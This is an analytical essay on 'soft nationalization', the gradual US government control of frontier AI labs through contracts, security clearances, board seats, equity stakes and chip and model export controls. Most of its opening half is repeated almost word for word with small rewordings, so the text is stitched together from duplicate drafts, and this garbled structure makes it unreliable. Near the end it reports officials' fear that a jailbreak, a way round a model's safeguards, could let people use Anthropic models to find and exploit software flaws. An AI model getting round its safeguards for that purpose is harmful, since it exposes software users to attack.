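# Soft nationalization: gradual US government control over frontier AI labs

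## What does "soft nationalization" mean, and why was it predicted?

Soft nationalization is a government's growing control over a private industry through many separate measures, without full ownership. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, an artificial intelligence (AI) strategy think tank, brought the term into the AI debate with a paper published on 27 August 2024. They predicted that the US government would gradually gain control over the country's frontier AI labs through contracts, security rules, oversight, licences and shareholdings. These labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Cheng and Katzke thought total nationalization, in which the state takes full ownership and control of a company or industry, was unlikely, and expected the government to try it only as a last resort.

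Cheng and Katzke use "policy lever" to mean any one measure that gives a government influence over a lab, such as a contract or a board seat. They describe these levers but do not recommend them. They wrote for people working on AI safety, whose plans they thought lacked a realistic picture of what the government would do. Other writers do want the state to take over. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that oligarchs should not hold what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction.

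### The argument in four steps

Cheng and Katzke predicted that the US government would seek more control over frontier AI labs, at least where national security is at stake. They pointed out that private American companies lead the field, citing an estimate that Chinese models trailed American ones by 18 months and others that put Chinese chipmaking five to ten years behind. They argued that advanced AI will matter for national security because it could strengthen cyberattacks, make autonomous weapons possible, and behave in ways its makers did not intend. They added that the government has for decades treated military and technological superiority as a top priority, and any challenge to it as a threat. They saw the 2022 export controls, which limited China's access to advanced chips, as a sign that the move toward greater government control had begun.

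The last step is the one most open to doubt. A government that wants the best technology can often just buy it. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* makes this case with electricity, steel, explosives, computing and the internet: armies depend on all of them, and yet the state remains a customer, often not even the largest. (Explosives are an awkward choice, since American manufacturers need a federal licence to make them. A state can be a customer and a controller at once.)

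*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from nuclear technology and space launch. Nuclear technology began inside a wartime government programme, and no private company may develop nuclear weapons. Private launch companies developed under federal licences, with the government as their main early customer. In both cases the state ended up controlling the strategic uses without owning the underlying science. Cheng and Katzke expect something similar for AI, though their premises limit how far government control can go. If the government puts superiority first, it will avoid anything that slows American research unless China also agrees to slow down.

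### Why they did not expect a takeover

Cheng and Katzke give three reasons against total nationalization. American policymakers believe that private competition drives innovation, and would fear that ending it would lose the country its lead. The practical, legal and political obstacles would also be enormous. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion in 2024, with AI work closely tied to the rest of their business, and the chipmaker Nvidia was worth $3 trillion. Finally, the government could probably get what it wants from policy levers, at much lower cost.

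Events since then have weakened the argument from free-market belief. Lisa Klaassen, in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026), counts 40 companies in which Washington now owns equity, and sees these stakes as bids for control, unlike past bailouts. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), a Republican administration often obtained the shares in exchange for federal money that companies were originally supposed to receive without giving up equity. Cheng and Katzke's conclusion can survive without the free-market argument, since they list small stakes among the soft levers, but it then depends more on size and cost. The point about size fits Google better than OpenAI or Anthropic, which are standalone companies that a government could in principle buy without also buying a search engine.

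The prediction of soft nationalization was an argument against a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). He expected the change to come suddenly, as the response to Covid did. In early 2020 American officials were playing down the virus, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. He thought a frightening demonstration of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs, could have the same effect. He predicted that the leading labs would then merge and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought startups could not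 withstand Chinese espionage, and that no chief executive should have sole command of so powerful a weapon.

Aschenbrenner says this need not mean total nationalization. He compares the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and imagines labs joining a national effort more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). Cheng and Katzke acknowledge in a footnote that he allows for contracts and voluntary agreements, but maintain that most of his argument concerns a centralized, government-led project. They differ from him less over ownership than over structure and speed. He expects one merged effort after a shock, while they expect several competing labs under rules that tighten over years.

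The idea of a single project won some official support. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

Aschenbrenner, like Cheng and Katzke, presents his main claim as description. *Against Aschenbrenner* rejects that defence and argues that his story about national security helps to bring about the dangerous world it describes. The same worry applies, more mildly, to Cheng and Katzke, because people in government could treat their list of levers as a set of options rather than a forecast. Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* reports that researchers at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, used their paper.

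### Thirteen sets of levers

The list has thirteen sets of levers in four groups. Within each set, the options run from ordinary regulation towards full state control.

| Group | Sets of levers | A mild option | A strong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Oversight; management; joint projects | A one-off contract | Merging a lab's teams into a federal agency |
| Operations | Limits on development, customers, uses and computing power | A duty to report large training runs | A ban on training above a set size |
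| Security | Rules on staff, research secrecy, cybersecurity and containment of models | Security clearances for key researchers | Conscription of key researchers |
| Finance | Shareholding; profit rules and special taxes | A 10–25% stake | Full acquisition |

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. A security clearance is government permission to see classified information. Officials grant it after a background check and can withdraw it.

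Shareholding is one example of how government control could escalate. The government might begin with a minority stake of 10 to 25 percent, by buying stock or putting in new capital. It might then require a golden share, which carries a veto over major decisions. With 51 percent or more of the votes, it would control strategy outright while private investors stayed on, as happened at General Motors in 2009. Finally, it could buy out all the other shareholders. Cheng and Katzke cite the railway company Conrail, in 1976, as a precedent for a full buyout.

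However, the size of a government's stake in a company is a poor guide to the power it brings. Adam Thierer says in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. By contrast, S. Yash Kalash proposes in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026) that governments be allowed to hold small stakes in AI companies through a separate fund, with capped or suspended voting rights so that officials could not steer the models. The public would share in the profits, and the companies would continue to make their own decisions.

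Cheng and Katzke also wrote three scenarios to show how a government might combine levers. They offer them as illustrations and do not call any of them likely. In the middle one, it is late 2029 and American intelligence learns that China has made a breakthrough in swarms of AI-controlled drones. The news leaks. The US government, which has mostly left its labs alone, finds itself behind and responds with five measures:

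- It sets up a development partnership and requires labs to commit substantial resources to military AI.
- Key researchers and engineers must hold security clearances.
- Export controls restrict the sharing of important research with people in non-allied countries.
- Government representatives take seats on the labs' boards, to keep the work directed at defence.
- Companies need a permit to own or use the most advanced chips.

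None of these five measures requires the government to own shares in a lab. Cheng and Katzke do not explain how the measures interact, but the combined effect is fairly easy to trace. A lab that wanted to resist the partnership would still need chips, and the government would decide who gets them. The directors could press for military work, which only employees with clearance could do. The export rules would narrow the market for the results. The lab would still have private shareholders and a chief executive, but it would have lost much of its say over what to research and with whom. Cheng and Katzke rate this as a medium level of government control.

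In Cheng and Katzke's low-control scenario, China and Saudi Arabia lure away American researchers in early 2027 with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. The US responds by limiting where key researchers may travel and requiring them to work for US-based organizations. It also places permanent liaisons inside the labs and pays for joint research. "Low" describes control over companies, and the restrictions on researchers are substantial. Only the high-control scenario, set in 2035, includes a full acquisition, and the government buys a biotech startup whose AI can design lethal viruses rather than a frontier lab.

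### Ownership and control

The best-known criticism of the argument came from Akash, a commenter on the paper at LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI and reasoning. Akash supported the work but found its case against total nationalization the least convincing part, because the reasons it gave treat AI as a normal technology. Akash argued that the outcome depends mostly on how worried the government becomes about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In Akash's view, a very worried government would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles and end up with full nationalization or something that looked the same in practice.

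*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) identifies a possible legal route, the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president require companies to prioritize contracts needed for national defence. It also gives the president powers over the distribution of essential materials and services. The government might use those powers to take so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This could resemble nationalization even though the companies would keep their owners.

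Cheng replied that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. It cares more about cyber operations, weapons and keeping technology from China than about how a company sells software to accountants. If it can get the control it wants without buying the labs, ownership adds legal and political trouble for little gain. Cheng also thought policymakers, who were far less focused on superintelligence than AI researchers were, might need three to five years to catch up. During those years they would use milder measures, even if total nationalization eventually followed.

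I find the distinction between owning and controlling persuasive, but it does not fully answer Akash.

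## What does "soft nationalization" mean, and why was it predicted?

Soft nationalization is a government's growing control over a private industry through many separate measures, without full ownership. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the artificial intelligence (AI) strategy think tank Convergence Analysis, brought the term into the AI debate with a paper of 27 August 2024. They predicted that the US government would gradually gain control over its frontier AI labs through contracts, security rules, oversight, licences and shareholdings. Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Cheng and Katzke thought total nationalization, in which the state takes full ownership and control of a company or industry, was unlikely, and expected the government to try it only as a last resort.

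Cheng and Katzke use "policy lever" to mean any one measure that gives a government influence over a lab, such as a contract or a board seat. They describe these levers but do not recommend them. They wrote for people working on AI safety, whose plans, they thought, lacked a realistic picture of what the government would do. Other writers do want the state to take over. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that oligarchs should not hold what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction.

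### The argument in four steps

Cheng and Katzke predicted that the US government would seek more control over frontier AI labs, at least where national security is at stake. They noted that private American companies led the field, citing estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by 18 months and Chinese chipmaking was five to ten years behind. They argued that advanced AI will matter for national security because it could strengthen cyberattacks, make autonomous weapons possible, and behave in ways its makers did not intend. They also argued that the US government has for decades treated military and technological superiority as a top priority, and any challenge to it as a threat. They saw the 2022 export controls, which limited China's access to advanced chips, as a sign that soft nationalization had begun.

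The last step is the one most open to doubt. A government that wants the best technology can often just buy it. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* makes this case with electricity, steel, explosives, computing and the internet: armies depend on all of them, and yet the state remains a customer, often not even the largest. (Explosives are an awkward choice, since American manufacturers need a federal licence to make them. A state can be a customer and a controller at once.)

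*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from nuclear technology and space launch. Nuclear technology began in a wartime government programme, and no private company may develop nuclear weapons. Private launch companies grew up under federal licences, with the government as their main early customer. In both cases the state ended up controlling the strategic uses without owning the underlying science. Cheng and Katzke expect something close to this for AI, though their premises limit how far government control can go. If the government puts American superiority first, it will avoid anything that slows American research unless China also agrees to slow down.

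### Why they did not expect a takeover

Cheng and Katzke give three reasons against total nationalization. First, American policymakers believe that private competition drives innovation, and would fear losing the country's lead in AI if they ended that competition. Second, the practical, legal and political obstacles would be enormous. In 2024, Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, with AI work integrated into the rest of their business, and the chipmaker Nvidia was worth $3 trillion. Third, the government could probably get what it wants through policy levers, at much lower cost.

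Events since then have weakened the argument from free-market belief. Lisa Klaassen, in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026), counts 40 companies in which Washington now owns equity, and sees these stakes as bids for control, unlike past bailouts. A Republican administration obtained the shares, often in exchange for federal money that originally carried no such condition, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Cheng and Katzke's conclusion can still hold without the free-market argument, because they list small stakes among their soft levers, but it then depends more on size and cost. The size argument fits Google better than OpenAI or Anthropic, which are separate companies that a government could in principle buy without also buying a search engine.

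They were arguing against a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) by 2027 or 2028. He expected the change to come as suddenly as the response to Covid in early 2020, when some American officials were still playing down the virus weeks before the country shut down and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. He thought a frightening demonstration of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs, could prompt a similarly sudden response. He predicted that the leading labs would merge and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner thought startups could not withstand Chinese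 espionage, and that no chief executive should have sole command of so powerful a weapon.

Aschenbrenner says that this need not mean total nationalization. He compares the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and imagines labs joining a national effort more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). Cheng and Katzke acknowledge in a footnote that he allows for contracts and voluntary agreements, but maintain that most of his argument concerns a centralized, government-led project. So they disagree with him more about structure and speed than about ownership. He expects one merged effort after a shock, while they expect several competing labs under rules that tighten over years.

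The idea of a single project won some official support. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

Aschenbrenner presents his main claim as description, as do Cheng and Katzke. *Against Aschenbrenner* rejects that defence, arguing that his story about national security helps bring about the dangerous world he describes. The same worry applies to Cheng and Katzke, though to a lesser degree, because officials could use their list of policy levers to choose what to do as well as to forecast what will happen. Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* reports that researchers at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, used their paper.

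### Thirteen sets of levers

The list has thirteen sets of levers in four groups. Within each set, the options run from milder measures towards closer state control.

| Group | Sets of levers | A mild option | A strong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Oversight; management; joint projects | A one-off contract | Merging a lab's teams into a federal agency |
| Operations | Limits on development, customers, uses and computing power | A duty to report large training runs | A ban on training above a set size |
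| Security | Rules on staff, research secrecy, cybersecurity and containment of models | Security clearances for key researchers | Conscription of key researchers |
| Finance | Shareholding; profit rules and special taxes | A 10–25% stake | Full acquisition |

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. A security clearance is government permission to see classified information. Officials grant it after a background check and can withdraw it.

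The shareholding options, for example, range from a minority stake to full ownership. The government might begin with a stake of 10 to 25 percent, by buying stock or putting in new capital. It might then require a golden share, a special share that carries a veto over major decisions. With 51 percent or more of the votes, it would control strategy outright while some private investors stayed on, as at General Motors in 2009. Finally, it could buy out all the other shareholders, for which Cheng and Katzke cite the railway company Conrail in 1976 as a precedent.

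However, the size of a government's stake in a company is a poor guide to how much control it brings. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) says that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. By contrast, S. Yash Kalash's *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026) proposes that governments hold small stakes in AI companies through a separate fund, so that the public shares in the profits. The fund's voting rights would be capped or suspended to leave decisions with the company and prevent officials from steering the models.

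Cheng and Katzke also wrote three scenarios to show how a government might combine levers. They offer them as illustrations and do not call any of them likely. In the middle one, it is late 2029 and American intelligence learns that China has made a breakthrough in swarms of AI-controlled drones. The news leaks. The US government, which has mostly left its labs alone, finds itself behind and responds with five measures:

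- It expands a development partnership and requires labs to commit substantial resources to military AI.
- Key researchers and engineers must hold security clearances.
- Export controls restrict the sharing of important research with people in non-allied countries.
- Government representatives take seats on the labs' boards, to make sure that the work speeds up defence projects.
- Companies need a permit to own or use the most advanced chips.

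None of these measures requires the government to own shares in a lab. Cheng and Katzke do not explain how the five interact, but a lab that wanted to resist the partnership would still need chips, and the government would decide who gets them. The new directors could press for military work from inside the company, while the clearance system would determine which employees could do it. The lab would keep its private shareholders and chief executive but lose much of its say over what to research and with whom. Cheng and Katzke rate this as a medium level of control.

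In Cheng and Katzke's low-control scenario, China and Saudi Arabia lure away American researchers in early 2027 with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. The US responds by limiting where key researchers may travel and requiring them to work for US-based organizations. It also places permanent liaisons inside the labs and pays for joint research. "Low" describes control over companies, and researchers who could no longer take jobs abroad might not consider the control low. Only the high-control scenario, set in 2035, includes a full acquisition, in which the government buys a biotech startup whose AI can design lethal viruses rather than a frontier lab.

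### Ownership and control

Akash, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI and reasoning, supported the paper but found its case against total nationalization the least convincing part. Akash thought Cheng and Katzke were reasoning as if AI were a normal technology, and argued that the outcome depends mostly on how worried the government becomes about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In Akash's view, a very worried government would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles to full nationalization, or do something that looked the same in practice.

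*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to a possible legal route, the Defense Production Act. This 1950 law lets the president require companies to prioritize national defence contracts, and it also grants authority over the distribution of essential materials and services. The government might use that authority to take so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The outcome could resemble nationalization even though the companies would keep their owners.

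Cheng replied that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. It cares about cyber operations, weapons and keeping technology from China, and less about, for example, how a company sells software to accountants. If it can get the control it wants without buying the labs, ownership adds legal and political trouble for little gain. Cheng added that policymakers paid far less attention to superintelligence than AI researchers did and might need three to five years to catch up. He expected them to use some of the levers during those years, even if total nationalization eventually followed.

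The distinction between owning and controlling is sound, but it does not fully answer Akash, because a government that feared superintelligence itself might not be satisfied with controlling a few military uses. Cheng's only remaining reply is the point about timing, and on that view soft nationalization could be a step towards a takeover rather than an alternative to one.

Another LessWrong commenter wondered whether the government could gain the same control over a lab informally and mostly without announcement, and one reader mentioned Paul Nakasone, the former head of the National Security Agency who had joined OpenAI's board. If such pressure works, a list of formal levers will leave out some of the government's influence.

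### Which measures count?

The paper also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader objected to the term "soft nationalization". The reader said that contracts and some kinds of oversight seemed too weak to be called nationalization, and that most American industries face plenty of regulation without anyone calling them nationalized. One author agreed that the label "definitely breaks down on a case-by-case basis".

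The definition matters because governments tend to add rules as an industry grows. If every rule counts as soft nationalization, the prediction comes true whatever happens. Kalash counts subsidies, dependence on government purchases and export controls, alongside equity stakes, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. Under that definition, US farms would also count as nationalized, and would have for a long time.

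Cheng and Katzke promised a fuller report in late 2024 on the legal basis of each lever, its side effects and how likely the government was to use it. That report seems never to have appeared. Convergence Analysis's list of publications, which runs to February 2025, includes the August paper but not the fuller report, and none of Cheng's later posts is a sequel. The think tank moved on to the dangers of a race to superintelligence and the economics of AGI. Cheng became director of research at the Windfall Trust, where, according to the Future of Life Institute's *How to Rebuild the Social Contract After AGI (with Deric Cheng)*, he works on jobs, taxes and inequality. The prediction therefore has no probabilities attached and no threshold for judging it right or wrong.

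Other writers define the term differently. Thierer uses "hard" nationalization for outright government ownership and "soft" for equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships. His meaning of "soft" is much narrower than Cheng and Katzke's and leaves out clearances and export controls. The Cairo Review's mid-2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* starts from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It keeps the broad meaning but emphasizes who has the right to make decisions, above all about releasing a model. It describes three stages in which the government first gains visibility into the labs, then requires its permission for some of their activities, and finally integrates the labs into its own operations.

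The emphasis on decisions is the most useful of these ideas, because it allows a stricter test. Three questions will do for any measure:

1. **Which decision moves to the state?** If a lab must report a large training run, officials learn something, but the lab still decides whether to go ahead. If it must ask for approval, that decision has moved.
2. **Can the company refuse at a bearable cost?** A lab can turn down an ordinary contract and lose some revenue. Turning down the government is another matter when officials also control its supply of chips.
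3. **Has a decision in fact changed?** A veto that nobody has used is weaker evidence than a plant that stayed open.

The U.S. Steel share passes this test. The decision was whether to close a plant, the company could not simply ignore the government's special rights, and the plant stayed open. A passive 5 percent stake in an AI lab would fail the first question, although Thierer would call it soft nationalization. His definition excludes a compulsory security clearance, even though it lets the state decide who may do certain work.

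By this test, Cheng and Katzke's prediction would be wrong if AI became far more powerful and the labs still made the important choices themselves, however many agreements they had signed. It would also be wrong if the government seized a lab outright without taking the intermediate steps first.

Looking for changed decisions can miss government influence, because companies can anticipate a veto. According to the Cairo Review, some AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access to their new models, whether or not any rule requires it. A company in that position may drop a plan before any official objects, so outsiders would see no refusal.

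## What influence do contracts, clearances, board seats and export controls give the state?

### Contracts

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with the frontier AI labs Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, according to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO 2025), but the government could end up paying much less.

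Even the full $200 million would matter so little to OpenAI that the company could walk away from it. The contract runs for two years, so it pays at most $100 million a year. TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* put OpenAI's revenue at $10 billion a year in June 2025, so the contract was worth at most 1 percent of revenue. By the end of November 2026, revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to The Wall Street Journal, and the contract's share was at most about 0.2 percent.

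The 2025 contracts paid for prototypes, and the Pentagon has since moved on to wider use. In early 2026 OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on classified networks. On 1 May the Pentagon announced similar agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) notes that the Pentagon did not say in its announcement how much the companies would receive, if anything. In August ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Some of the other contracts are small. The journalist Jack Poulson describes one that pays OpenAI $3.5 million to train US Cyber Command in AI.

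A contract lets the government decide what a lab builds for it. How much influence this gives the government over the rest of the lab is harder to tell, because most of the terms are secret. The Intercept sued for the contract documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that all four of the 2025 agreements contain an "information sharing" clause, under which data passes in both directions, and that the Pentagon expects the labs to influence how it uses their technology. This relationship is closer than an ordinary software sale, but it gives the companies a say in military practice as well as giving officials information about the companies.

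Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that an expanded version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom refuse a military request. OpenAI says that this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon removed it. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and a government lawyer at first confirmed that this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

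If OpenAI is right, a lab refused a term central to how its model behaves and still kept the contract. If the lawyer's first answer was right, the Pentagon bought a change in the model's behaviour, but only in the version made for it.

Labs have also used contracts to restrict the government. OpenAI said in 2025 that agencies using its models under the contract had to follow its usage policies. When it agreed to the classified deployment, it announced three "red lines" on military use, and it later renegotiated the terms on surveillance. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Fortune (2026), said the new language significantly improved the surveillance terms but did not address autonomous weapons. Other legal experts doubted that OpenAI could enforce the restrictions. OpenAI may not be allowed to see how the government uses its models, which would make compliance hard to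 check.

The Pentagon's bargaining power comes mostly from having several suppliers. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". With eight companies signed up, the military loses less when one lab refuses, and that lab knows a competitor will take the work. This gives the government some influence over the terms on which labs sell to it, but not over which models they train or what they sell to everyone else.

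### Security clearances

A lab that wants to work with classified information needs government clearances for the company and for the employees who will see the information. Employees cannot apply on their own. An agency, or a contractor that already has access, must sponsor the company and show that the work requires access. For most defence contractors, the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then carries out the background checks and decides who is eligible. The rules for contractors also require the company's senior manager and board chair to hold clearances.

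Security clearance holders sign a nondisclosure agreement that binds them for life. They may share classified information only with people who have the right clearance and need the information for their work, so they may not be able to tell their own manager. If they break the agreement, they can lose their clearance and, in serious cases, be prosecuted.

The government can also take a clearance away, and the courts give it wide discretion to do so. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of a decision to deny one. Losing a clearance ends a person's access to secret government work, but not necessarily their career. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, for example, lost his clearance in 1954, and with it his role as a government adviser on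 nuclear weapons, but he went on running the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

AI researchers need a clearance only if they have access to classified information, and no general rule requires one for training a frontier model. Cheng and Katzke identify compulsory clearances for key researchers as a possible lever of government control, but the government has not used it. The labs do not appear to publish how many of their staff hold clearances, so it is hard to say how much of their research the clearance system affects.

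The government does, however, have strong control over who does classified work. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, while frontier labs recruit worldwide, so a lab must staff classified projects from a smaller pool. Some of its best researchers may be unable to join, or even to learn what their colleagues are doing. A lab's leaders may have to approve work that only a few of them can examine.

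OpenAI presents its cleared staff as a safeguard. According to Sacra's *OpenAI Pentagon Deal Sets Procurement Standard*, the company said that its classified deployment would run only in the cloud, that it would keep control of the software that enforces its safety rules, and that cleared OpenAI employees would stay involved. This is sensible because it lets someone from the company see what the model is doing. But the government decides which employees are cleared. If it withdrew their clearances, OpenAI could no longer see how the military was using the model, though the military might still have it.

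Clearances let the state, rather than the lab, decide who may do classified work. A lab can avoid this by declining the work, but it could not if the government classified frontier research itself, because researchers without clearances would then lose access to their own field.

### Board seats

Paul Nakasone, a retired general, led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command until February 2024. He joined OpenAI's board that June and was still a director when the company restructured in October 2025. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which in September 2024 gained the power to delay a model's release. If the government did have influence over him, it would have some say in whether a release is delayed, one of the most important decisions a lab makes.

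OpenAI rebuilt its board after the directors briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The LessWrong reader who brought up Nakasone wondered whether officials had pressed the company to accept members they approved of, but offered no evidence beyond Nakasone's appointment.

A simpler explanation for Nakasone's board seat is that OpenAI needed to protect its models from foreign spies and wanted to sell to the government. Few people know more about countering spies than a former head of the NSA, and his contacts would be useful for both purposes. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in 2024 and won its Pentagon contract in 2025. Companies were also hiring retired generals long before AI became a concern.

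In their 2024 paper, Cheng and Katzke describe forced appointments as a way for the government to gain influence, citing the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In September 2008 their federal regulator took control of both companies, assumed the powers of their boards and replaced their chief executives. Neither company chose these changes to gain expertise. By contrast, OpenAI's existing board chose Nakasone, who, like any director, owes his duties to the organization he serves.

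Several kinds of evidence could still show state influence behind a voluntary appointment:

- a message in which an official proposed the name, or made a contract or licence depend on it;
- a right for the government to choose the director's successor;
- regular reports from the director to an agency about the board's business;
- a decision, such as a delayed release, that the board changed at an agency's request through that director.

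The last would be the most convincing, but none of these has come to light in Nakasone's case. Former officials can also help a company influence the government, by telling it what the government wants to hear and whom to call.

People have since moved in both directions between the labs and the national security world. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, among them Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. The same month Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, became a trustee of the body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. These appointments bring the two worlds closer together, and people who share a background may come to agree without anyone applying pressure, which could matter a great deal over time.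 But they give the government much less influence than a board seat it controlled would, and no frontier lab is known to have such a seat.

### Export controls on chips

Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad or to foreign persons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls on AI chips. They began in October 2022 with limits on sales to China, and have since grown, though not steadily.

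The most ambitious export control, the AI Diffusion Rule, never took effect in practice. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, in its last days. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That August, it agreed to relax security controls on certain chip sales to China by granting licences to Nvidia and its competitor AMD in return for 15 percent of their revenue from those sales.

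The Commerce Department tightened export controls on AI chips again in November 2026. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the new rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The loophole allowed Chinese companies that could not buy the chips to rent them in data centres in other countries and train models there over the internet.

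The rule set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows that a data centre, wherever it is, will use them to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

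Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores just under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of them, a small number for a company training a frontier model. Operators also have to add up the chips in data centres that work together as one, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by spreading chips across sites.

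The rule adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that they will reach unauthorized users. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, as long as the exporter reports the shipments.

Export controls shift some decisions from chip sellers to the state. The government can stop Nvidia from selling a finished product to a willing buyer. Foreign data centres must also check who owns their customers, and the government can refuse them chips if it objects to those owners.

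American labs can buy chips at home without an export licence, and the exemption protects their projects in the five countries, while their Chinese competitors find computing power harder to get. The chip rules are therefore weak evidence that the government controls American labs, even though Cheng and Katzke treated the first of these rules as the start of soft nationalization. The rules show that Washington is prepared to control the industry's supplies, but it would need a further step, such as the domestic permits in Cheng and Katzke's drone scenario, to use those supplies against a lab.

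Not every rule has become stricter. In September 2025 the government expanded its controls to cover affiliates of foreign companies on its restricted lists, but it suspended the change that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

### Export controls on models

The AI Diffusion Rule also contained the first controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The government never enforced the controls, and the November 2026 rule removed them, so for most of this period a lab needed no export licence specifically for its models.

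On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could have access to its two most capable models. The requirement covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. One of the models, Fable 5, was open to the public, while the other, Mythos 5, was available only to selected organizations. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply, because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice.

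Government officials feared that a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, would let people use the models to find and exploit software flaws. According to The Cairo Review, public reporting suggests that Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, alerted the government to the problem.

Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

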